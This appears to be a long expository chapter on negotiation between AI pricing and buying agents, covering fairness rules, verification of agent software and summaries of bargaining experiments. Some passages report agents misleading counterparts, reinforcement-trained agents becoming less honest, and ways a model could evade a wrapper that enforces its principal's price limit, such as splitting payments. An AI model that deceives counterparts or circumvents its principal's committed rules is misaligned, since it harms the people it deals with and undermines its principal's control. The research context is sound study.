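Two honest programs with the same fairness rule can still fail to trade. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's pricing agent that makes a single offer to a buyer's agent. Both agents estimate what the item is worth to the buyer, but they use different information. For example, the seller's agent might use customer records, while the buyer's agent has information about its principal's needs.

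Suppose both principals think the buyer should keep a fifth of what the bicycle is worth to him. At a value of $100, this gives the fair price of $80. (Xie leaves out the seller's costs, so these are shares of the whole value, not of the surplus.) The seller's agent asks for 80 percent of its own estimate, and the buyer's agent pays up to 80 percent of its own. In general, a sale requires

(1 − η) × *m*ₛ ≤ (1 − σ) × *m*ᵦ

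where *m*ₛ and *m*ᵦ are the seller's and buyer's estimates, η is the share the seller promises to leave, and σ is the share the buyer requires. The table assumes that the buyer's agent puts the value at $100.

| Seller's estimate of the value | Price she asks | Most the buyer's agent will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $72 | $80 | Sale at $72 |
| $100 | $80 | $80 | Sale at $80 |
| $105 | $84 | $80 | No sale |
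| $115 | $92 | $80 | No sale |

In the last row, a fair rule produces the hard price. Tiny disagreements can prevent a sale. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all sales fail, even when the estimates differ by at most a dollar.

Haggling would save many of these sales, but Xie's seller makes only one offer. The buyer could also require just a tenth of the value, so that his agent would pay up to $90 and could trade with a seller whose estimate was as high as $112.50. But a seller who knew about this allowance could ask for $90. It would be safer for both agents to start from the same benchmark, such as recent sale prices.

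### Proof of the signal and proof of the rule

Xie distinguishes two kinds of proof that could help a buyer's agent judge whether a seller who asks for $92 is being greedy. Execution evidence shows that the seller's announced rule produced the price. Signal evidence shows what information the seller's agent had about the value.

Execution evidence would show that the seller is not being greedy. It would also reveal her agent's estimate of $115, since $92 is 80 percent of that. But if the buyer's agent gives the two estimates equal weight, it raises its own only to $107.50 and will pay at most $86, so there is still no sale. Signal evidence, such as a mechanic's report of new gears and brakes, might raise its estimate to $115, and then it would accept $92.

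Neither proof guarantees a correct estimate, since a fair rule can run perfectly on false data. A buyer may also want proof of what the seller authorised her agent to do and which data it used. Xie treats authorisation, data and execution as links in a chain and multiplies their coverage. If proofs cover 90 percent of what matters about each, together they cover only about 73 percent.

Proof cannot resolve a disagreement between principals who want different shares of the value. If the seller promises to leave the buyer a tenth and the buyer insists on a fifth, full transparency only lets them see why they cannot trade. Xie notes that a protocol could compare an offer with a limit the buyer has committed to without revealing that limit.

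### Who gains from the proof

Suppose the bicycle is worth $115 to the buyer, but his agent initially values it at $100. If the seller's rule requires her to ask for $92, signal evidence turns a failed sale into one that gives the buyer $23 and the seller $32. But if she would otherwise have come down to $80, the sale would have happened anyway, and the evidence only moves $12 from the buyer to her.

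Xie concludes that sellers may provide too little proof of restraint, because buyers share the benefit through fewer mistaken refusals and less checking. They may also provide too much proof that justifies higher prices. The amounts at stake can be large. In a field experiment by Dubé and Misra that Xie cites, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 percent over the best single price and cut consumers' total gain by 23 percent, although more than 60 percent of consumers paid less.

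Proof of restraint can also lead principals to give their agents looser instructions. In Xie's numerical example, with units read as hundreds of dollars, an item is worth either $100 or $300 to the buyer. The seller can leave her agent free to aim at buyers with high estimates, or restrict it to prices that buyers with low estimates would also accept. The buyer can require either 5 or 25 percent of the estimated value. Without proof, the seller leaves her agent free and the buyer requires 25 percent. The seller averages about $85 and the buyer about $24. With proof, the seller restricts her agent and the buyer requires only 5 percent, which raises their averages to about $110 and $56, before the cost of the proof.

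This result is fragile. Xie assumes that the strict requirement costs the buyer $22.30, partly because it rules out some good deals. The buyer loosens his requirement in response to proof only if this cost is between $21.99 and $22.78. Outside that range, the seller still restricts her agent when she can prove it, but the buyer requires the same share with or without proof. The proof is then worth less than $2 to her instead of more than $24, so she may not pay for it. Nobody has yet tested the model on real buyers and sellers.

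### Checking the messages

A language model, with its billions of numerical weights, is harder to inspect than a formula for 80 percent of an estimate. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a counterpart may only be able to query such an agent, or may know little more than which company made it.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a layer that sits between two negotiating agents and checks every message against formal rules. It blocks messages that break a rule, such as a late offer or an auction bid that would reach a rival bidder. The layer is designed for Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Neither protocol checks whether a negotiation is fair or efficient.

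They tested the layer on two small Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself over 100 units each of two goods. Each side valued one good twice as highly as the other, and the two sides preferred different goods, so an even split of both goods yields only 75 percent of the largest possible total value. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations, and the last two columns include only those that ended in a deal.

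| Model | Kind of negotiation | Deals reached | Share of the largest total value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured messages | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured messages | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
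| Llama 4 Scout | Structured and checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

Checking made the results more consistent but hardly changed the average. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed conversations and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed, so the true rate of deals was about 97 percent.

The layer would do little for a buyer who faces a tough seller, because a price of $92 is a valid message. It also cannot detect manipulation through well-formed messages. One of its rules requires an agent that concedes two turns in a row to state a reason. This could hinder a fair agent, which concedes in this way when it matches a counterpart's concessions.

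A second experiment shows that valid messages can hide differences in how models bid. The models took part in an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding its true value. The bidder with the highest value won every time. However, Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. A company that replaced one model with the other could change how its agent bargains without any visible change in the protocol. Albayaydh and Zhao argue that a checking layer could catch such changes, but theirs has no access to a bidder's true value, so it would accept a bid of 75 as well as one of 90.

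### Checking the software

Other methods verify what produced the messages. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program, can issue a signed statement of exactly which program it is running (remote attestation). *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes this from proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Without that proof, a company that runs models for others can secretly substitute a cheaper one, as *NanoZK* (2026) explains. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic systems that prove an output came from a committed model and a given input, though these proofs require a lot of computation.

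For a negotiator, the instructions matter as much as the model, because the same model can split the surplus or press for most of it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) commits separately to the model's weights and to a configuration that includes the hidden prompt, so a company that changes the prompt has to make a new commitment to the configuration but not to the weights. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent from running if its model, tools or prompt differ from an approved version, although so far it has run only in a simulation without signed reports. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reviews another system, in which each agent's messages carry a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration.

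With such a commitment, a seller could confirm, without seeing the prompt, that a buyer's agent is the same one that refused $92 last week, which would help agents build reputations. She would not learn from it how an agent she has never dealt with will respond to $92.

### A simple rule around a private model

A seller does not need to understand the buyer's model if a simpler program makes the final decision. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system to prove that an agent's safety checks had run, but it could also provide this arrangement.

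1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the check and controls everything that goes in and out of the agent.
2. A trusted execution environment loads the wrapper and records its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The developer loads the private agent inside the wrapper.
4. With each response, the environment signs a statement that contains the wrapper's hash and a hash of the input and response.
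5. The recipient compares the first hash with that of the published code, and the second with the messages actually exchanged.

In tests on Amazon's cloud, Jin and colleagues altered the check 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the response 100 times, and the verification caught every change. The system made responses about a third slower and needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which would be a minor expense for most negotiations.

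A buyer could use such a wrapper to block any agreement above $80. The seller would see the rule and proof that it was running, while the model's prompt and the buyer's true limit stayed private. Comparing a price with $80 is simple arithmetic, so this rule would be more reliable than the checks in the experiment, which used AI models that made many mistakes, including one that caught only 54 percent of unsafe content.

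The buyer's model could still evade the rule by agreeing to $80 for the bicycle and $12 for delivery, unless the wrapper counts all payments. Code that the model executes might also bypass the wrapper, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts that cannot run as code. The seller also has to trust the cloud company. The proof does not prevent the buyer from sending a second agent, or writing to her himself, after the first agent refuses.

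The wrapper could also draw the random number for an agent that accepts $92 six times in ten. But the buyer could run the wrapper repeatedly and send the seller only the answer he liked, unless both sides helped set the number beforehand.

### Whether models believe the proof

None of this helps if the seller's agent ignores valid proof. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten models as inventors' agents, which had to decide how much about an invention to reveal to a potential investor. An inventor has good reason to reveal everything in a secure environment that deletes it all if the talks fail. Over 2,000 runs, another model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

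| What the agent learned about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not secure | 0.303 |
| It is secure, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.468 |
| It is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.091 |

On average, the ten models disclosed barely more after a passed attestation than after a bare claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 disclosed less. All ten disclosed less after a failed attestation. The attestations were simulated, and the experiment measured disclosure, not prices. Still, a seller's agent that treats proof this way might believe a bluffing buyer almost as readily as one with a verified limit of $80. It would be safer to have ordinary code check the signature and set the model's asking price.

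### Contracts and mediators

Binding contracts avoid some of these problems because they control what agents do, regardless of how their models work internally. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two language models cross a board of coloured squares and often need each other's chips to move. In one version, the models can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but a player that has already received help can break its promise.

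The researchers let the models negotiate a contract before the first move. Some contracts became code that transferred chips automatically, and a player that could not transfer the chips it owed scored zero. Others stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model judged at each turn whether the agreement applied. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. In the bicycle sale, a contract would protect a buyer who pays before delivery. But it would enforce a price of $92 just as well as $80, and a tough seller will not sign a contract that limits her to $80.

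*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four mechanisms for encouraging cooperation, namely contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation. It tested six language models in four games in which selfish play makes everyone worse off. The models consistently defected when they played once without any of these mechanisms. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, while repeated play was much less effective when partners changed. Selection for higher earnings increased cooperation under these mechanisms, whereas it had eliminated the cooperative agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Coin Game.

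A mediator in this sense is a third party that publishes its plan in advance and acts for whoever delegates to it. For example, a marketplace could offer to trade bicycles at $80 when both buyer and seller delegate, and to refuse any higher price when only the buyer does. A seller would then need to know only the marketplace's plan and whether the buyer had delegated. But another marketplace could make the opposite offer to sellers, refusing any price below $92 on their behalf.

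## Telling a tough counterpart from a fair one

On an ordinary website, a buyer's agent has no mediator's plan or verified code to rely on, so it has to judge from the seller's behaviour whether she is tough or fair. It can do this with Bayesian learning, the method the negotiating agent Nice Tit for Tat used to estimate which issues its counterpart cared about.

### What one opening price reveals

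Suppose 30 percent of sellers are tough and the rest are fair. Tough sellers open at $92 nine times in ten. Fair sellers usually open at $80, but two times in ten they open at $92 to test the market. Out of 100 sellers, 27 tough ones and 14 fair ones open at $92, so a seller who opens at that price is tough with probability 27/41, or about 0.66. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 0.90. If the seller opens at $80 instead, the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.05.

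The second sign has to be new evidence. A fair seller who is testing the market may well repeat her price once or twice, so a repeated $92 is weak evidence that she is tough. An agent that counted three repetitions as three new signs would put the probability of a tough seller above 0.99. The initial estimate of how many sellers are tough matters just as much. If only 5 percent were, four in five of those who opened at $92 would be fair.

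Sellers may also behave differently because they are dealing with a program. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people divided 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent, and offered less to the agent. If fair sellers open at $92 four times in ten when they face a program, the probability that a seller who opens at $92 is tough is only 0.49.

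A seller can also change her approach partway through a negotiation. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) cites a survey that describes such changes as a core difficulty for any method that must reach a conclusion within one meeting. The paper's agent limits how far a single observation can move its estimate. This guards against a misleading opening but slows learning in talks that may last only a few rounds.

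### How detection can reward toughness

Suppose the agent answers $92 with an offer of $80, which a fair seller accepts but a tough one rejects by walking away. If the seller is tough with probability *p*, holding firm at $80 earns the buyer 20 × (1 − *p*) dollars on average, while giving in and paying $92 earns him $8. Giving in is better once *p* passes 0.6. After a single opening at $92, *p* is 0.66 and holding firm earns an average of only $6.83, so an agent that only maximises the buyer's gain pays $92.

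Over many sales, an agent that follows this policy earns an average of $15.08, compared with $14.60 for one that always holds out for $80. Sellers who open at $92 gain far more than those 48 cents. A tough one earns $32 instead of nothing, and a fair one who was only testing the market earns $32 instead of $20. Every seller who opened at $80 would have earned more by opening at $92. If they all learn this and the agent keeps giving in, the buyer's earnings fall to $8 per sale.

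A well-designed agent would notice the change. Once more than about 26 percent of fair sellers open at $92, that opening no longer pushes *p* above 0.6, and holding firm is again the agent's better choice. The imitators then come down to $80, having lost nothing by opening high. To profit from looking tough, they would have to keep refusing for a while after the agent makes its offer.

Even if the buyer's agent identified every seller correctly, it would pay tough sellers $92 and fair ones $80, so a seller choosing her own agent would choose a tough one. To discourage this, the buyer's agent must commit before the talks to refusing tough sellers, even when giving in would earn more. Detection still helps such an agent avoid refusing fair sellers by mistake.

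### Imitating the stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model bargaining in which flexible players can pass for stubborn ones. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts any offer that gives him at least that much, and refuses everything else. A flexible player starts by choosing a stubborn type to imitate. If offers can follow one another quickly, his only real options are then to keep imitating that type or to give in. Any other move reveals that he is flexible, and he then does best to accept the other side's demand almost at once.

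The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. Even a small initial chance that a player is stubborn can have a large effect, because flexible players give in as time passes and anyone still holding out looks increasingly likely to be stubborn.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006), a set of lecture notes on the article, derives how fast each side gives in. Suppose the seller holds out for $92 and the buyer for $80, and delay shrinks both sides' gains at a rate *r*. The buyer would gain $8 by giving in now, and $12 more if the seller gave in first. Waiting and giving in are worth the same to him if the seller gives in at a rate of 8*r*/12, or 0.67*r*. The seller would gain $20 by giving in now, and also $12 more if the buyer gave in first, so the buyer has to give in at a rate of 20*r*/12, or 1.67*r*, to make her indifferent.

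These rates favour the buyer. Because flexible buyers drop out quickly, a buyer who holds out soon looks stubborn, while a seller needs longer to look equally stubborn. Unless the seller starts with enough credibility to make up for this, she must sometimes give in at the very start. The table assumes a 30 percent chance that the seller is truly stubborn.

| Chance that the buyer is truly stubborn | Who gives in at the start | Flexible buyer expects | Flexible seller expects |
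|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The buyer, always | $8.00 | $32.00 |
| 1% | The buyer, 80% of the time | $8.00 | $29.57 |
| 5% | The seller, 1% of the time | $8.07 | $20.00 |
| 10% | The seller, 25% of the time | $10.96 | $20.00 |
| 30% | The seller, 51% of the time | $14.17 | $20.00 |

The first row shows an agent known to make the best of every situation. But a 5 percent chance that the buyer is truly stubborn is enough to limit a flexible seller to $20, the same amount she would have earned by asking for $80. The fair demand is easier to defend than the hard one because a seller who gives in to it still gets half the surplus. However, at 5 percent the buyer gains almost nothing because delay uses up the rest of the surplus. In 1.5 percent of meetings, both sides are truly stubborn and never agree.

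Abreu and Gul also find that delay disappears as real stubbornness becomes very rare, if players can choose among many demands to imitate. Each side's share then depends only on the two sides' patience. Two equally patient sides settle at $80. If delay costs the buyer twice as much as it costs the seller, the seller gets two-thirds of the surplus, at a price of $86.67.

A software agent can imitate patience as easily as stubbornness. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, an agent's patience was a number in its prompt, which could differ from how much delay hurt its principal. Both sides knew the stated numbers, which explained 90 percent of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus that the experimental design produced.

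### Ten terms of a car sale

The players in these models use everything they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, colour, delivery date and warranty. Random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. All the agents ran on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba.

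Some agents received a prompt that sorted the counterpart's priorities into critical, important and flexible. It advised them to use the critical items as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. There were four conditions, with 100 negotiations in each. In the table, 0 is the point at which a side would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
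|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had a list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The buyer's gain is well outside the margin of error. The seller's loss is less certain, but the list clearly didn't help, and more negotiations failed. Buyers with a list gained 0.016, which could easily be chance.

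The agents had taken in the information. Cosentino and colleagues had another model compare the preferences mentioned in each agent's written reasoning with the counterpart's five most important ones. By the middle of the talks, the informed buyers' accuracy was above 0.7. High accuracy from an agent with a list shows little more than that it read the list, but agents without one also did better than chance.

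The weakness was in the sellers' offers, which tended to move towards what the sellers thought the buyer wanted and usually gained them little or nothing on their own priorities. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got his choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers did not get a higher price in return. On average, the final price when a seller gave up her preferred model or interior was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. A seller like this who learned how much the buyer wanted a bicycle lock would probably include it for free.

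The final price also had little to do with how much either side cared about price. It followed the first price proposed, so a tough seller would gain by naming a high price first, whatever the buyer's agent had worked out about her.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade. Before every offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining the two. In the table, a distance of 0 means no other deal could have helped one side without hurting the other.

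| Agents | Had to state a trade | Distance from an efficient deal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither informed | No | 0.084 | 5% |
| Neither informed | Yes | 0.095 | 5% |
| Both informed | No | 0.053 | 13% |
| Both informed | Yes | 0.058 | 20% |

Information made the deals more efficient, but stating trades did not. The rise in failed talks from 13 to 20 percent may be due to chance, since the failure rate for uninformed agents without the trade plan fell from 13 percent in the first experiment to 5 percent in this one.

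In one exchange, for example, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for $7,000 for his old car. The seller offered to include the accessories if the price for the old car went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but hers cancelled what he had asked for. The template allowed this because it did not require agents to respond to the trade already offered, which they must do to reciprocate.

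The main results also held with DeepSeek-R1, another large open model. When only the seller had a list, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016, and stating trades brought no clear improvement here either. DeepSeek's buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's.

Some of this generosity may come from the prompts. Every agent was told that a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having, and from the sixteenth turn it was urged to converge. A developer who wants a conditionally fair agent would have to leave such instructions out, because an agent following them would accept $92.

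### When one side knows the other's limit

Newer models have a similar weakness when they bargain only over price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other knew only a range. With all five models, the informed side got less than half of the surplus, although theory predicts that it will take most of it.

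On the scale of the bicycle sale, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller who knew the buyer would pay up to $100 settled for about $71.50 on average. A Claude Opus 4.7 buyer who knew the seller would take as little as $60 paid about $86. For GPT-5.5, the prices were about $76 and $87. When both sides knew both limits, every model's average was between $77 and $80.

The informed agents tried to use their advantage by misleading their counterparts, but they still got the worse half of the deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side opened with an extreme price and the informed side conceded towards it. Another model rated the informed agents' honesty at slightly above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

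Training can teach a model to profit from what it knows. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning to maximise its own gain. As a buyer that knew the seller's limit, it lowered the price by about 45 percent of the surplus, which would be $18 on the bicycle, but it became less honest. When the buyer and seller trained together, they reached fewer deals than before, and the prices generally favoured the seller. A fair-minded principal would probably object to the dishonesty as well as the prices.

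### People, language models and a Bayesian program

A program can also do the inference exactly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a program with people and language models in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each other colour had a private value between 10 cents and $1 that differed from player to player. The players took turns proposing swaps.

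The program starts with every set of values the other players might have and eliminates those inconsistent with their answers. For example, if a player refuses ten red chips in exchange for ten green ones, the program eliminates every set in which a red chip is worth more than 50 cents to that player. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

The researchers recruited 216 people to play for money, then replayed the same games with the program and with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Groups of Bayesian programs captured 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people captured 59 percent and GPT-4o captured 62 percent. Gemini captured 42 to 45 percent across the different versions.

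People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose one-for-one chip swaps, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have cost them money. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers. The Bayesian programs asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

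Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment did not measure what a generous model would lose to a greedy program. Qian and colleagues expect that more demanding counterparts could exploit the models, and they suggest that people may become more aggressive when they realise they are facing a model that tends to concede.

The Bayesian program also has a weakness. It assumes that everyone accepts any swap that brings a gain, and it follows that rule itself. If a buyer refused $92 because it was unfair, a seller's agent built this way would conclude that he could not afford $92 and would ask for less. He would get a lower price, but only because the agent misread his refusal. As a buyer, the same agent would accept $99, so it can be exploited even when its inferences about values are excellent.

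### Whether models adjust to a counterpart's style

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models can tell what type of counterpart they face. Each of 13 models bargained over a price with scripted counterparts 1,800 times. Every counterpart had a hidden limit, degree of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and the models reported their estimates of all three as the talks went on. The leading models' estimates did not improve over ten rounds, and they were worst at judging stance.

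The researchers then gave the models the probabilities that a perfect Bayesian would have calculated, much like telling the buyer's agent that the seller is tough with probability 0.66. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1 percent of the gap between its earnings and those of a near-ideal strategy. Telling it the counterpart's actual type closed the gap completely. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained little from either. The strongest models could therefore act well when they knew the counterpart's type for certain, but they made poor use of probabilities, which are all they would have in a real negotiation.

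The counterpart's tone also misled the models. Some scripts used messages that reflected the counterpart's stance, and others used messages that revealed little about it. All 13 models earned less with the informative messages, by up to 6 percent of the surplus. According to Zhang and colleagues, warm messages led the models to concede too much. Yet the scripts chose each price before writing the message, so a friendly tone never changed the offer. A seller could exploit the models' response to warmth by asking for $92 in a friendly message.

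Each model also kept its own style. Some opened far from the middle and held their position, while others conceded quickly. These differences between models were much larger than any one model's changes in behaviour across six families of counterpart.

An agent could score higher on this test without being fairer, because the score counts only the agent's own gain and the scripted counterparts never learn that being tough gets them more. It could raise its score by taking advantage of conciliatory counterparts and giving in to aggressive ones, which is the opposite of conditional fairness.

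Smaller models also failed to adjust to who held the stronger position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied bargaining over a house that the seller would sell for $225,000 or more and the buyer would buy for up to $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint of $230,000. The researchers then varied the alternatives and time pressure facing one or both sides. When copies of GPT-4o-mini bargained with full details of the house, they typically settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, even when the seller had the advantage. The study tested only four small OpenAI models, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

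Training can make a model firmer with difficult sellers without making it kinder to fair ones. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer trained to maximise its surplus got more than three times as much surplus from sellers who insulted it as the best untrained model did, and more than eight times as much from sellers who refused nearly every offer.

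A fixed style also makes an agent easy to identify. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, copies of the same model bargained with each other, and the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's Qwen. As a seller against the other companies' leading models, the best Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the surplus. A buyer who knows that a seller's agent runs on that model can guess how the agent will bargain before it names a price.

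## The MIT negotiation competition: warm agents against dominant ones

A principal who cannot change the model behind an agent can still change its instructions. In February 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a large competition to find out which instructions work best when every agent uses the same model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026, describes the results. The researchers compared friendly agents with forceful ones, which is not the same as comparing fair agents with tough ones. But they also measured how often each agent reached a deal and how much it got, and whether toughness benefits an agent depends on both.

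### How the competition worked

Entrants from more than 40 countries each wrote a prompt for an agent that had to play any role. In a practice round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Entrants could then revise their prompts, and 197 of them sent agents to the final, which covered a used chair, a rental contract and a job contract. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

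All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers told it to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's prompt. Either agent could walk away without a deal.

The chair sale resembled the bicycle sale. The buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120, and the seller could sell hers to the store for $40, so the surplus was $80 and a price of $80 split it equally. Both sides earned nothing if they failed to agree. The two contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if the talks failed.

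The organisers judged each agent on its own gain, the total gain in the contract negotiations, the number of messages it needed, and how satisfied its counterparts were. They measured satisfaction with a standard questionnaire about the outcome, the process, the relationship and whether the negotiation seemed fair.

Vaccaro and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for its emphasis on warmth and, separately, on dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing sympathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant pursuing one's own interests firmly or forcefully, for example through ambitious opening offers. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and the agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect.

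### More deals on slightly worse terms

The table shows how an agent's gain changed with 50 more points of warmth or dominance. The average gain includes failed negotiations. "Unclear" marks effects too small to distinguish from chance.

| Negotiation | Warmth: average gain | Warmth: gain per deal | Dominance: average gain | Dominance: gain per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (practice round) | +$6.00 | −$6.00 | −$1.00 (unclear) | +$0.50 (unclear) |
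| Chair | +$3.00 | −$1.00 (unclear) | +$3.00 | +$4.00 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points (unclear) | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points (unclear) | +10 points (unclear) |

Warm agents earned more on average in all four negotiations because they reached more deals, although they usually earned less from each one. When negotiating over the chair, the average agent reached a deal 68 percent of the time. An agent 50 points warmer would reach one about 78 percent of the time.

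Dominant agents claimed more value per deal in the chair and job negotiations. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that aggressive agents were also more likely to reach an impasse, but the statistics link this more to their coldness than to their dominance. Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues connect dominance to impasses only indirectly, through longer conversations, with 50 more points of dominance adding about two messages. Counterparts routinely walked away from an agent called The Art of the Deal, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). That agent scored 100 for dominance but also 0 for warmth.

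Warm agents also created more total value in the contract negotiations, almost entirely because they reached more deals. Nearly every completed job contract was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, whoever negotiated it, and every impasse was worth 1,000.

These effects are small compared with the differences between one negotiation and the next. Together, the two scores explain only 0.2 percent of the variation in gains in the chair negotiations and about 1 percent in the rental negotiations. A company that bargains with thousands of suppliers might notice the benefit of a warmer prompt, but the benefit would be too small to notice in a single sale.

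Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether warmth and dominance together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. They found no interaction for deal rates, agents' own gains or satisfaction. The only significant interaction, for the total value of completed job contracts, was tiny. An agent called Therapist 2.0 scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance and did well on most measures, but the results suggest that each trait helped separately and that combining them added little extra.

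### When a tougher price stops paying

An agent's average gain is its deal rate multiplied by its gain per deal. To apply the chair results to the bicycle, suppose the average seller's agent sells at $80 in 68 percent of its negotiations. The bicycle's surplus is half the chair's, so the price effects are half as large.

| Seller's agent | Price | Gain per deal | Deal rate | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
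| Average | $80.00 | $20.00 | 68% | $13.60 |
| 50 points warmer | $79.50 | $19.50 | 78% | $15.21 |
| 50 points more dominant | $82.00 | $22.00 | 68% | $14.96 |
| Both | $81.50 | $21.50 | 78% | $16.77 |

The more dominant agent gains $2 per deal. Its higher price would no longer benefit it if its deal rate fell below about 62 percent, because 0.62 × $22 is roughly $13.60. An agent that demands more can still benefit after a larger fall in its deal rate, as the next table shows.

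| Price | Gain per deal | Deal rate needed to match the average agent | Deal rate needed to match the warmer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $84 | $24 | 57% | 63% |
| $88 | $28 | 49% | 54% |
| $92 | $32 | 43% | 48% |
| $96 | $36 | 38% | 42% |

If the hard price of $92 lost the seller only one sale in ten, she would still earn far more than at $80. She would earn less if more than three in eight of the buyers who would have agreed to $80 refused $92, the same threshold as in the market of refusers and accepters. The competition cannot show how many buyers' agents would refuse, because Vaccaro and colleagues related deal rates to the wording of prompts, not to the prices agents demanded. The dominant agents' extra $2 is also much less than the $12 difference between the fair and hard prices.

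How much a refusal hurts an agent also depends on what happens next. Frequent rejections did little harm to the Bayesian programs in the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues studied, because a program lost only one turn when a swap was rejected and could propose another later. In the MIT competition, an agent that reached an impasse lost the whole deal.

### Warm manners and unequal prices

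Two of the warmest agents, both scoring 95 for warmth, sold the chair on very different terms. Mr. Nice Guy, which scored only 20 for dominance, thanked the buyer in every message and came down from $100 to $80, which split the gains equally. Therapist 2.0 sympathised with its buyer's tight budget, asked about his plans for the chair, and sold it to him for $126 with a small cushion. The seller gained $86, while the buyer lost $6, not counting the cushion, because he could have bought a similar chair from the store for $120.

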